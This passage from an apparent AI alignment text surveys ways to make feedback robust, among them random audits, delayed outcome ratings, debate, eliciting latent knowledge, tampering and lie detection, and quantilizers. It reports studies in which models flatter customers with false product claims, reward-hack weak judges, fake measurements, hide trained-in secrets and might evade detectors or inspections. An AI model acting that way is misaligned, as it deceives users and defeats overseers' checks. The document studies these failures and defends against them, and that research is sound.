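Economists have studied when to pay to verify a report since *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), which considers a firm whose profits outsiders can see only through a costly audit. When the rules for auditing are fixed, the firm has to pay investors the same amount whenever there is no audit. Otherwise, it would report whichever profit let it pay the least. Under some further assumptions, the best contract requires an audit only when profits are low. This resembles debt, where a firm either pays what it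 owes or declares bankruptcy and has its finances examined.

Townsend then shows that random audits can do better. Suppose a firm owes 50 after a good year, when it earns 100, but only 10 after a bad one. Falsely reporting a bad year saves it 40, but if an audit exposes the lie, it loses the 50 it would have kept by reporting honestly. If the firm cares only about its average income, auditing 45% of reported bad years is enough to keep it honest, because 40/(40 + 50) is about 44%.

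Unlike a firm, which has reason to understate its profits, an AI agent usually has reason to overstate its success, so developers should concentrate inspections on claims of success. They have little need to check when an agent admits, for example, that it left half the files unopened.

Townsend also notes that if penalties can be unlimited, the chance of an audit can be as close to zero as you like. This works for a firm that understands the contract, but a system that learns by trial and error has to receive the penalty to learn from it. If inspectors check one episode in 10,000, a system that cheats 10,000 times has a 37% chance of never being caught. A system that acts on its beliefs about its grader, as the late version of o3 did, might respond to the threat alone.

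### What inspections require

The calculations assume that an inspection reveals everything that matters. If the inspector opens the vault but doesn't ask about the guards, V is another proxy, and the system can still gain by using force. If inspections miss a kind of cheating half the time, the owner has to inspect twice as often to deter it, and if they always miss it, no inspection rate is high enough.

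What inspectors can see may matter more than who they are. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) studies AI judges that check another model's work. In one example, the judge could spot an error only when it could compare the answer with a source passage. In the question-answering tests, judges saw the question but not the source knowledge, and the system performed worse after their checks than before.

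The system must also be unable to tell which episodes someone will inspect. Suppose half the nights each have a 9% chance of inspection and the other half a 1% chance. The average is 5%, which is above the 4.5% threshold, but a system that can tell the nights apart will cheat on the second half. Cloud and colleagues' grid agent did something similar when it headed for ghosts on squares that nobody checked. The owner can prevent this by choosing nights at random after they are over, so that the system can't know during a night whether it will be inspected. But the evidence has to last until then, and a system could take its picture down before morning.

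Finally, the harm must be reversible, or small enough to accept. At a 5% inspection rate, nobody learns of 19 out of 20 injuries, and a penalty for the other one doesn't undo the guard's injury. Developers can train a system in a simulation where nobody gets hurt, but then the system may learn to behave well only in simulations.

### Mixing cheap and expensive feedback

Full inspections are expensive, so developers will probably combine them with cheaper scores. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested such mixtures on text-classification tasks. They assumed a correct label cost $1 and a label from a small, less accurate model cost $0.10. They trained a larger model first on the cheap labels, then on the correct ones.

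With $65 to spend, buying only cheap labels worked best and gave 70% accuracy. With $257, the best mixture had about nine cheap labels for every correct one and gave 77%. With $4,097, buying only correct labels worked best and gave 87%. Cheap labels helped until the model had learned most of what it could from them, after which money was better spent on correct labels.

These results support inspecting some episodes even when the budget is small, but they may be too optimistic for partial feedback. The small model's labels were informative on these tasks, and the larger model probably knew many of the answers already. In the vault, a score based on the picture alone is too high every time the system fakes the picture, so more of these scores only teach the system to fake more.

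Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels for the examples where the model's predictions were least certain, which helped on some budgets. Here, that method could miss good fakes, because a model trained on camera scores would give them a high probability of being real diamonds, so the owner should choose at least some inspections at random.

### Rating advice after its consequences

Some hidden facts come out on their own. A shopper who buys a television because a chatbot said it had 8K resolution will find out at home whether it does. *RLHS* describes a method that delays feedback until after such a discovery. The method simulates the outcomes, so training doesn't require people to experience real ones.

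In the main experiment, a chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products. A larger language model played a customer who had to ask the chatbot about the products and decide whether to buy one. The customer rated the chatbot either immediately or after learning whether the product met their requirement. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable one, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

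When trained on immediate feedback, a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility was −0.71. It had learned to tell customers what they wanted to hear, including that products had 8K resolution when they didn't. When it was trained on feedback given after the outcome, ratings averaged 0.41 but true utility rose to 0.18.

The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots based on Llama-3-8B and trained in the two ways.

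| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell which chatbot was better until they learned what they had bought. This is a clear case of feedback improving because evaluators saw more, even though what they wanted hadn't changed.

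The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfect, but they must not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Otherwise, the chatbot could earn a better rating by making claims that inflate the simulated outcomes as well as the customer's expectations. Outcomes simulated by the chatbot's underlying model were less accurate, but true utility still reached 0.12.

The researchers also prove a bound on how much an evaluator can miss by stopping too soon. Suppose each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, and the rewards at each step span a range of size R. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the difference in value between two policies is off by at most

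γ^(N+1) R / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, the bound is about 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The evaluator has to wait longer when the distant future matters more.

Waiting helps only with consequences that eventually reach the evaluator. In the study with people, those who bought nothing got no further information. If a chatbot wrongly told someone that no television met their needs, they would go home without one and never find out about the mistake. Customers also don't see harm to other people, and a simulator can't show consequences that it doesn't represent. If people had rated the ocean catalyst after a simulation that tracked only pH, they would still have approved of it.

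### Debate with a judge who can't see the evidence

An evaluator who can't inspect the work or wait for its outcome might ask two AI systems to argue opposite sides. In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, each system tries to convince a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, so each has reason to expose the other's mistakes. Proponents hope that defending the truth is easier than defending a lie.

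*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with judges who answered questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. Two models that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a program marked quotations as verified if they matched the text. For comparison, judges also questioned a single model, a consultant, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

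| Judge | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one a judge would probably like best. This made judges more accurate with debate and less accurate with consultancy. A few months earlier, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy (84% to 74%) when people did the arguing, but not when AI models did. The models used less than half as many quotations as the people.

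### Why words alone may not be enough

Suppose two informants watched the vault all night. One has to argue that the diamond is real and the other that it is a picture, and each earns a reward only if the judge agrees. Each could make the same speech whether the diamond was real or a picture, in which case the judge would learn nothing from them.

Economists call such messages cheap talk, because senders give up nothing by sending them and nobody can verify them. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, prove that competition between debaters doesn't rule this outcome out. In the worst case, even a judge who reasons perfectly does no better than without a debate. The theorem doesn't imply that debates will go this way, and Chen and colleagues note that it is compatible with the good results others have found.

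A check the judge can make breaks the symmetry, because its result depends on whether the diamond is real. The informant who says it is a picture can tell the judge to lift the left edge. The verified quotations played this role in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, and was highest when they could only quote. The researchers acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

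The best evidence that judges can manage without such a check comes from *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025). The judge, a language model that couldn't see images, decided between two models that could, using only their descriptions and arguments. On questions where models disagreed, the weakest of the four was right 30.7% of the time by itself. The judge was right 46.5% of the time after consulting that model and 59.3% after debates involving it. For the strongest model, the figures were 55.0%, 59.9% and 60.5%.

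However, each of these models argued only for the answer it believed, so the judge had to find honest mistakes rather than lies. Two honest descriptions of one image can expose a mistake without any further check. Models trained to win might become less honest. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), a program repeatedly rewrote debaters' prompts and selected them for winning. As in the work of Khan and colleagues, the judge couldn't read the story, and it generally gave more right answers when the prompts were more persuasive. But in one run, prompts built around deception overtook those built around rational argument in the last two of 20 rounds of selection.

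### Debate when the judge sees the whole answer

Much of the newest research gives the judge the full answer, so it tests whether debate helps the judge understand the answer rather than whether it reveals hidden facts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve math problems using scores from a weaker AI judge. Without debate, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after an early peak of 72.6%. When a second copy of the model was rewarded for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

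But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think this will probably happen unless developers restrict the players.

The judge's own ability also matters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These debaters had no hidden text to quote. The 57.6% is far below the 88% that people reached with verified quotations, but the questions were different, so the gap doesn't measure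 how much the quotations helped.

For hidden facts, debate is probably most useful for reducing how much the owner has to inspect. The owner can check the one claim on which the informants disagree instead of searching the whole vault. The owner could even check only a random sample of disputes, provided the penalties for false claims are large enough to satisfy the condition for deterrence.

This depends on someone raising the right question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that accurate statements can lead a debate to a correct verdict without controlling what else the judge concludes from it. Two informants who debate only whether the diamond is safe might answer correctly and still leave the owner thinking the night went well, because neither had a reason to mention the guard.

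Some checks are also too dangerous to make. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models debates in which experiments can reveal facts about the world but may have harmful side effects. If two systems disagree about whether a catalyst would use up the oxygen in the atmosphere, nobody should release it to find out.

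## Asking the AI system what the evaluator cannot see

Nobody would need to release the catalyst to discover the loss of oxygen if the AI system that proposed the catalyst had already predicted that loss and would report it when asked. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the research problem of training a system to report what it knows about events its evaluators can't see. "Latent" knowledge is information that the system uses but doesn't state. The three worked on the problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment.

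### A predictor and a reporter

Their main example is SmartVault, the full version of the vault with the diamond. The building has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner can't operate it and leaves the job to an AI system. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system tries out many sequences in the predictor and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the predicted footage. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake then looks as good as a plan that stops the thief.

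However, the predictor's internal calculations should differ between the two plans, because it can't reliably predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft without somehow accounting for the fake. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" If the answers are truthful, the owner can reject any plan that gets a "no" without understanding how the trick works. The score then depends on more than the camera image, so two outcomes that look alike can receive different rewards.

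The owner could instead install more cameras, perhaps with some watching the others. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but give two reasons not to rely on it. First, it might fail against a sophisticated enough system, and they want a method that works even in the worst case. Second, it seems dangerous to keep needing more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it, while that system searches for plans to fool the sensors and withholds what it knows.

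A truthful reporter still answers only the questions people put to it, so the owner has to think of asking about the guards too.

### Two reporters that do equally well in training

People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. They might let a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and reward the reporter for correct answers. They hope it will still answer correctly when a stronger AI does things nobody can follow.

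At least two kinds of reporter would perform perfectly in this training. A truthful reporter translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the reporter checks whether the diamond's location is inside the vault. An imitating reporter gives the answer that a person who saw the actions and the predicted footage would believe. Christiano and colleagues call these the "direct translator" and the "human simulator". The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

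| Case | Truth | Truthful reporter | Imitating reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the door locks and the thief leaves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: the thief takes the diamond on camera | No | No | No |
| Training: someone tapes a picture to the lens, and the tape shows | No | No | No |
| Deployment: someone swaps in a flawless fake | No | No | Yes |

The reporters disagree only in the last case, where nobody can supply the right answer for training. If people also mislabel 10 of 1,000 training examples, training favours the imitating reporter, because it matches all 1,000 labels while the truthful one matches 990.

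An imitating reporter doesn't help the owner, because its answers depend only on what a person could conclude from the footage and the actions. A reward based on those answers is therefore the same for the flawless fake as for the real diamond.

### Two attempts to favour the truthful reporter

Christiano and colleagues test each idea by looking for a plausible situation in which it would fail. They reject the idea if they find even one, because they want a method that works however the predictor reasons.

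A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks them and finds nothing wrong. In training, a reporter that imitates the observer then gives a wrong answer, while the truthful reporter gets it right.

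But a reporter could imitate an unusually thorough person who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would catch everything the operator could devise and so do as well in training as the truthful reporter, but it would later miss an attack that relies on facts about transistors that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics so that they can label more kinds of cases. Even then, training a network to predict the world may take far fewer resources than training one to explain it, so the predictor might still contain information that the best-informed person lacks.

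The other idea is to penalise reporters for using a lot of computation. An imitating reporter has to reconstruct a person's whole chain of reasoning to answer a single question, whereas a truthful one might just look the answer up in work the predictor has already done. But looking it up may take more computation as the predictor grows. Suppose imitating a person takes a million steps, and the truthful reporter needs one step for every thousand parts of the predictor. The truthful reporter then uses less computation than the imitating one if the predictor has a hundred million parts (100,000 steps), but more if it has ten billion (10 million steps).

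Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less convincing than the others, because some reasoning is so hard that imitating it would also take a lot of computation, and well-chosen training questions might exploit that. At the time, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

Their counterexamples show only that a method could produce an imitating reporter. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce when both do equally well. The argument about look-alike rewards has the same gap, because equal rewards don't determine which behaviour training would produce.

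### A test that some fakes pass

ARC later looked for a way to avoid training on human answers about tampering. The idea, called mechanistic anomaly detection, is that the predictor normally predicts an image of a diamond because the diamond is there. When the image comes from a fake, the cause inside the predictor is different. A tool that detected this unusual cause could raise an alarm even if nobody had ever seen that kind of fake.

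This works only if one can tell the two causes apart in a reasonable time. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores the question with an analogy from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. You pick a random whole number a below n, raise it to the power n, divide by n and see whether the remainder is a. Primes always pass, while most other numbers soon fail. For example, with n = 15 and a = 2, dividing 2¹⁵ by 15 leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2, so 15 isn't prime.

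A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 happens to be a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a factor of 561. Passing the test corresponds to the camera showing a diamond. A prime corresponds to a real diamond, and 561 to a fake that passes for a different reason.

Carmichael numbers are so rare that someone testing random numbers would hardly ever find one, but a search can make finding one more likely. Suppose an AI looks for a multiple of 3 that is above 3 and passes the Fermat test. No prime qualifies, so any number it finds must be one like 561. Similarly, a system that searches for plans that look good and meet some other requirement may find mostly fakes if honest plans rarely meet that requirement.

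Better tests, such as the Rabin–Miller test, catch Carmichael numbers. Rabin–Miller keeps halving the exponent. 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. If 561 were prime, that last remainder would be 1 or 560. Mathematicians found tests like this only in the 1970s, long after the Fermat test, and nobody knows an automatic way to get from the weaker test to a stronger one. A network might likewise learn to predict fakes without anyone being able to train a detector for them.

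The post's author knows of no two clearly different causes that are impossible to tell apart efficiently. But the claim that causes like these can always be told apart efficiently is so broad that the author gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

If the claim is false, other approaches fail along with anomaly detection. Rewarding truthful answers wouldn't help, because training can't produce a reporter that does something no efficient procedure can do. Studying the network's internal workings would face the same limit. In a sense the predictor wouldn't "know" that the diamond was a fake, although it would still help the system choose plans that used a fake.

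One fallback is to make sensors so robust that no system could defeat them by luck. A system would then have to search specifically for ways to tamper, and any system able to do that could perhaps also tell tampering from honest work. Alternatively, people could make tampering harder than the intended task. The author finds it frightening to depend on this when the most capable systems would tamper if they could.

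### Looking for tampering inside a model

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues tested several detection methods on small language models. In one of their four sets of tasks, a short Python program starts with a diamond in a vault and runs lines of code written for a "robber" and a "protector". It then measures how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the printed list of contents includes a diamond. In one example of tampering, the diamond is gone but an equally hard rock remains, and the code has overwritten the other two measurements.

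The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements. They had 5,000 simple programs without tampering and 20,000 harder ones. In 10% of the harder programs, all three measurements indicated a diamond but there was none. The detection methods had to rank real diamonds above fakes without labels for the harder programs.

One method used cases where tampering had only partly worked. If the vault shines like a diamond but the printed list has no diamond in it, something has probably interfered with the measurements. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to recognise such inconsistent cases. They hoped it would also detect tampering that falsified all three measurements.

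This probe did best on a second set of tasks, stories in which an AI sometimes deceives its auditors instead of making a profit, but it was far from perfect. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a model trained on the true answers. In the most realistic tasks, the model had to judge whether a function that passed its tests was correct, and the simple baselines beat the new methods. Failed tampering left no strong evidence in those tasks, and the model predicted the test results poorly.

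Roger and colleagues planted the fakes themselves, so the experiments don't show whether the methods would work on a system that had learned to tamper. But they suggest that evaluators should keep several separate measurements even if a system can fake them all, because its failed attempts may reveal the tampering.

### Secrets and lies in language models

Later experiments used models whose statements don't match what they act on. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes recovered correct answers from a model's activations even when its written answers were wrong. The model may therefore contain the information an evaluator needs, but that doesn't guarantee the evaluator can extract it.

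Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. A second AI, the auditor, then used various techniques to try to guess the secret. In every setting, the best techniques were variations on writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model continue.

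*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used models that already censor some of their knowledge, so it did not need to plant secrets in them. Asking a model to classify its own answer as truthful or deceptive worked well, and probes were a faster alternative that used fewer resources. General honesty training improved this self-classification in one model but not in the other.

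That sort of training had looked more promising in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Across a varied set of dishonest models, the best techniques were prompting models to be honest and training them on general examples that discourage deception. But in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues found that models trained to detect lies barely beat untrained ones on unfamiliar kinds of cases. Larger models given only instructions often did better.

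The most informative comparison comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. The paper counts a false statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. The researchers tested lie detectors on models instructed to lie and on 13 models they had trained to lie. One of the trained models used feminine word forms when translating a user's sentence into French, then told the user it had no information about their gender.

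The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest statements. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations during the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on activations during the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

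The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 when Cooney and colleagues used instructions to produce the same lies about gender, so its drop in score seems to come from the training rather than the kind of lie. This is a problem for using such detectors to repair feedback, because they would need to find dishonesty that a model learned in training.

A fourth detector, an AI judge that read the model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. The judge had an advantage, because the researchers had kept only examples in which that reasoning revealed the model's belief. They add that this method may work less well on more capable models, especially if those models get better at controlling what their reasoning shows.

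The advantage is hard to avoid because researchers need to know what the model believes to test a lie detector, and finding that out is itself a form of lie detection. The test therefore leaves out lies that no existing method can reveal. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support claims such as "we are 95% sure that this model doesn't believe it has a certain goal", but they think detectors could still be useful as one of several auditing tools.

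A developer might also penalise a model in training whenever a detector reports a lie. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* warns that the model might learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest. The detector's output would then be another observation that the system could fake. Training is less likely to teach evasion if developers use the detector only to check the model, not to train it.

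Even a perfect lie detector would miss a system that misleads its user without believing that it is doing so, as the agent in the CUDA example can.

### Describing a better evaluator

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to get more out of poor feedback by labelling each training example with a description of how good its evaluator is. When the system goes into use, developers give it a description of a better evaluator than any in training and hope that it behaves accordingly.

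In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. The reward for wrongly agreeing with the user was a number s, which varied from 0.5 to 1.5 in training, and the prompt included a label for how easily the evaluator was swayed. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1. The researchers then tested the model with a label for an evaluator with an s of 0. Across nine training runs, it accepted an average of 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The method worked in six of the runs and failed in the other three.

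The hidden diamond is a harder problem. Whenever s was below 1, honesty already got more reward than agreement, so about half of the training range rewarded the right behaviour and the model had to extend a pattern it had seen. But with the two reporters, no training case gives the truthful one more reward, and describing an evaluator who sees everything might just lead the system to imitate a more observant person.

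Harris and colleagues did use uniformly flawed data in their other experiment. They trained a model on political writing that was always slanted, with each piece labelled by its slant, and then asked for unbiased writing. Of its responses, 64.8% were even-handed, compared with 49.8% without labels. The model had scored 82% before this training, so the labels undid only part of the damage. It had also probably learned by then what unbiased writing looks like, but nobody can be sure that a system already has an idea of an evaluator who sees everything.

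### Where ARC's programme stands

According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), nobody has turned the idea of detecting unusual causes into a precise mathematical conjecture, and it is "mostly on the back burner" while researchers work on the more basic question of why trained networks perform well at all.

*Competing with sampling* explains that since 2025 ARC has focused on predicting a network's outputs more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. Running a network a million times may not reveal a disaster it would cause once in a billion runs. ARC hopes to estimate the chance of such behaviour from the network's structure, then train the network to lower that estimate. Researchers would watch the structure form during training, because it could in principle be hidden in a finished network.

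ARC has a working method for one simple class of networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes how to estimate a network's average output without running it, and for wide networks the estimates are more accurate than those from sampling. But the networks have random weights, so they haven't learned anything yet. ARC compares the result to the first step in a proof by induction.

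David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has written a series of posts on the programme's difficulties. One difficulty that bears on hidden knowledge comes up in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. An explanation of a network can't cover everything, so it has to focus on whatever accounts for the network's good performance. A plan to deceive people later might contribute nothing to that performance, and the explanation could leave it out. In the same discussion, a researcher who has returned to ARC replies that ARC has much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than it did a year earlier.

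Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its programme as a bet that neural networks have good explanations and that finding those explanations isn't much harder than training the networks. He thinks the first claim is very likely and gives the second less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI that broadly surpasses humans makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

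## Capability limits that would make feedback robust

Until someone can reliably find out what an AI system knows, developers can instead train on partial feedback but limit the system so that it can't exploit what the evaluator misses. In the vault, for example, honest guarding became the best policy once the system could no longer place pictures or hurt guards. Developers can also limit how far ahead a system plans, what it knows about its feedback, how hard it optimises, and how far its abilities exceed the evaluator's.

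| Limit on | What it blocks | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | The system can't bring about the worse of two look-alike outcomes | Tasks that need the missing ability | Someone overlooks a route, or the system finds a new one |
| Planning | Training doesn't reinforce tricks that pay off later | Good plans that nobody would approve in advance | The trick takes only one step |
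| Knowledge of the feedback | Faking becomes less reliable than honest work | The system knows less about what people want | Trial and error finds the blind spots anyway |
| Optimisation | Training stops before it finds or settles on the trick | Performance | The system already used the trick before training |
| Lead over the evaluator | Fewer outcomes look alike | Work that evaluators couldn't judge | The evaluator still lacks the facts |

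### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent needs some limit on its capabilities. In their model, a designer gives an agent a fixed proxy reward that depends only on the outcome. The agent knows exactly how the world works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. True values lie between −1 and 1.

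Their first theorem uses three quantities:

- V is the safety threshold, the lowest average true value the designer will accept.
- B is the most an agent can achieve on average by optimising a reward unrelated to the designer's goals, counting negative true values as zero.
- p is attainability. For a single outcome, this is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the worlds it might be in. The theorem uses the highest such chance for any outcome.

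If the agent meets the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/B) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − B))]

bits of information about the true reward. Suppose V is 0.5, B is 0.01 and p is one in a million. The expression in square brackets is then 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33, so a safe reward needs at least 2.3 million bits.

The bracket is the minimum number of bits the designer must supply per outcome. Outcomes picked blindly are worth 0.01 on average, and a designer who wants a list of outcomes worth 0.5 on average must supply at least 2.33 bits for each one. The list must also be long, because the agent probably can't bring about any of the outcomes on a short one. If the chance that the agent can bring about each outcome is at most one in a million, the list needs about a million entries.

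One comparison carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which a large company could collect. The information needed totals about 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. The requirement becomes hopeless only when attainability is much lower. At one in a trillion, for example, the designer would need 2.3 trillion bits. Attainability could well be that low if each "outcome" describes the whole world in detail.

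The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. Real values are related. For example, if it is good for the diamond to be safe with the lamp on, it is almost certainly good with the lamp off. Suppose 40 yes-or-no facts describe each outcome, which makes about a trillion outcomes, and the owner cares about only two of those facts. There are 780 possible pairs of facts and four ways the owner could want each pair to turn out, so 12 bits are enough to specify a perfect reward for all trillion outcomes.

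The theorem's scope therefore depends on how much of what people value follows simple patterns. Marklund and colleagues assume that human preferences are too complex to write down. But a reward model built from a language model has already learned a lot about those preferences from human writing, and that information also counts towards the total.

In the model, a reward based on observations is a proxy that gives the same score to outcomes the evaluator can't tell apart. It can't carry more information than it takes to write down its scores. If the evaluator can distinguish 1,000 observations and gives each a whole-number score from 0 to 255, the reward carries at most 8,000 bits. Where the theorem requires 2.3 million bits, no choice of those scores would be safe. An evaluator who saw everything wouldn't face this cap, but the designer would still have to supply the 2.3 million bits.

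Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could keep updating the reward while the agent works, instead of setting it once in advance. This would help with problems that people notice. They also leave open whether the theorem applies to systems that developers train for a limited time and then freeze, since such systems may not be optimising any reward when people use them.

### How much optimisation helps

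A second, more hopeful theorem from the same paper compares the agent with the best policy for someone who knows nothing about the world or the designer's goals. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. This baseline differs from the 0.01 in the earlier calculation, which came from competently pursuing the wrong goal.

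Suppose several policies are equally good for someone so uninformed, and the agent picks among them at random, leaning slightly towards those with a higher proxy reward. The theorem states that some proxy and some degree of leaning will beat the uninformed baseline, however little information the designer can supply, provided only that some of these policies sometimes turn out better than others.

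The proof's proxy is a faint copy of the true reward plus unrelated noise. An evaluator's scores may not have this form, as the vault shows. Suppose the system starts by guarding honestly 45% of the time, leaving the door open 45% of the time, using the picture 5% of the time and using force 5% of the time. Optimisation then multiplies the chance of each policy by e^(λR) and rescales the results to add up to 1. R is the policy's expected reward when seeing a diamond earns 1, and λ measures how hard the system optimises.

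| λ | Expected reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.99 | −0.43 |

A little optimisation helps because it mostly replaces the open door with honest guarding, but further optimisation replaces honest guarding with cheating. If all four policies start out equally likely, even the slightest optimisation lowers the true value, because force earns a high reward and does a lot of harm.

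The developer can't tell from the training reward when to stop, because it rises throughout. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers measured a true reward separately while they trained language models. In two models, cheating began when the true reward levelled off, and in two others when it dropped. A developer who can't inspect enough episodes for training might still inspect enough to notice the true reward levelling off or dropping.

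### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit on optimisation that doesn't require anyone to recognise a trick. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her design, the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected proxy reward, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

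A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to take any given action as the base distribution is. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 actions from the base distribution fakes an observation, and q is 1%. The quantilizer then fakes at most 100 × 1/10,000 = 1% of the time, even if every fake gets a top score. An agent that maximised the same reward might fake every time. The bound covers harm of any kind, however clever the system is, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

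Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when quantilization is the best approach. Carey treats true value as the proxy reward plus an unseen part. If the unseen part is never positive and lowers true value by at most k on average when people demonstrate the task, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. No other strategy has a better guarantee.

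The guarantee disappears if the unseen part can also be very good. Some of people's actions might do great harm and others equally great good, and a quantilizer could keep the harmful ones and drop the good ones. Imitating people is then the only method sure to do no worse than they do. *When to use quantilization* adds that quantilization is worth using only if doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator is enough for the task.

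Carey also tested quantilizers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In all three, they earned more true reward than agents that maximised the proxy. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only when q was 1%. They did slightly worse than imitation at pinball, the one task where the guarantee applied in theory.

Tricks that take several steps are harder to limit. If a trick needs five actions in a row, and the base distribution takes each one 10% of the time, the trick happens by chance once in 100,000 attempts. A quantilizer that picks each action separately with q = 10% could do it every time, whereas one that picks a whole plan at once would do it at most once in 10,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming costs are independent.

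### Staying close to a starting model

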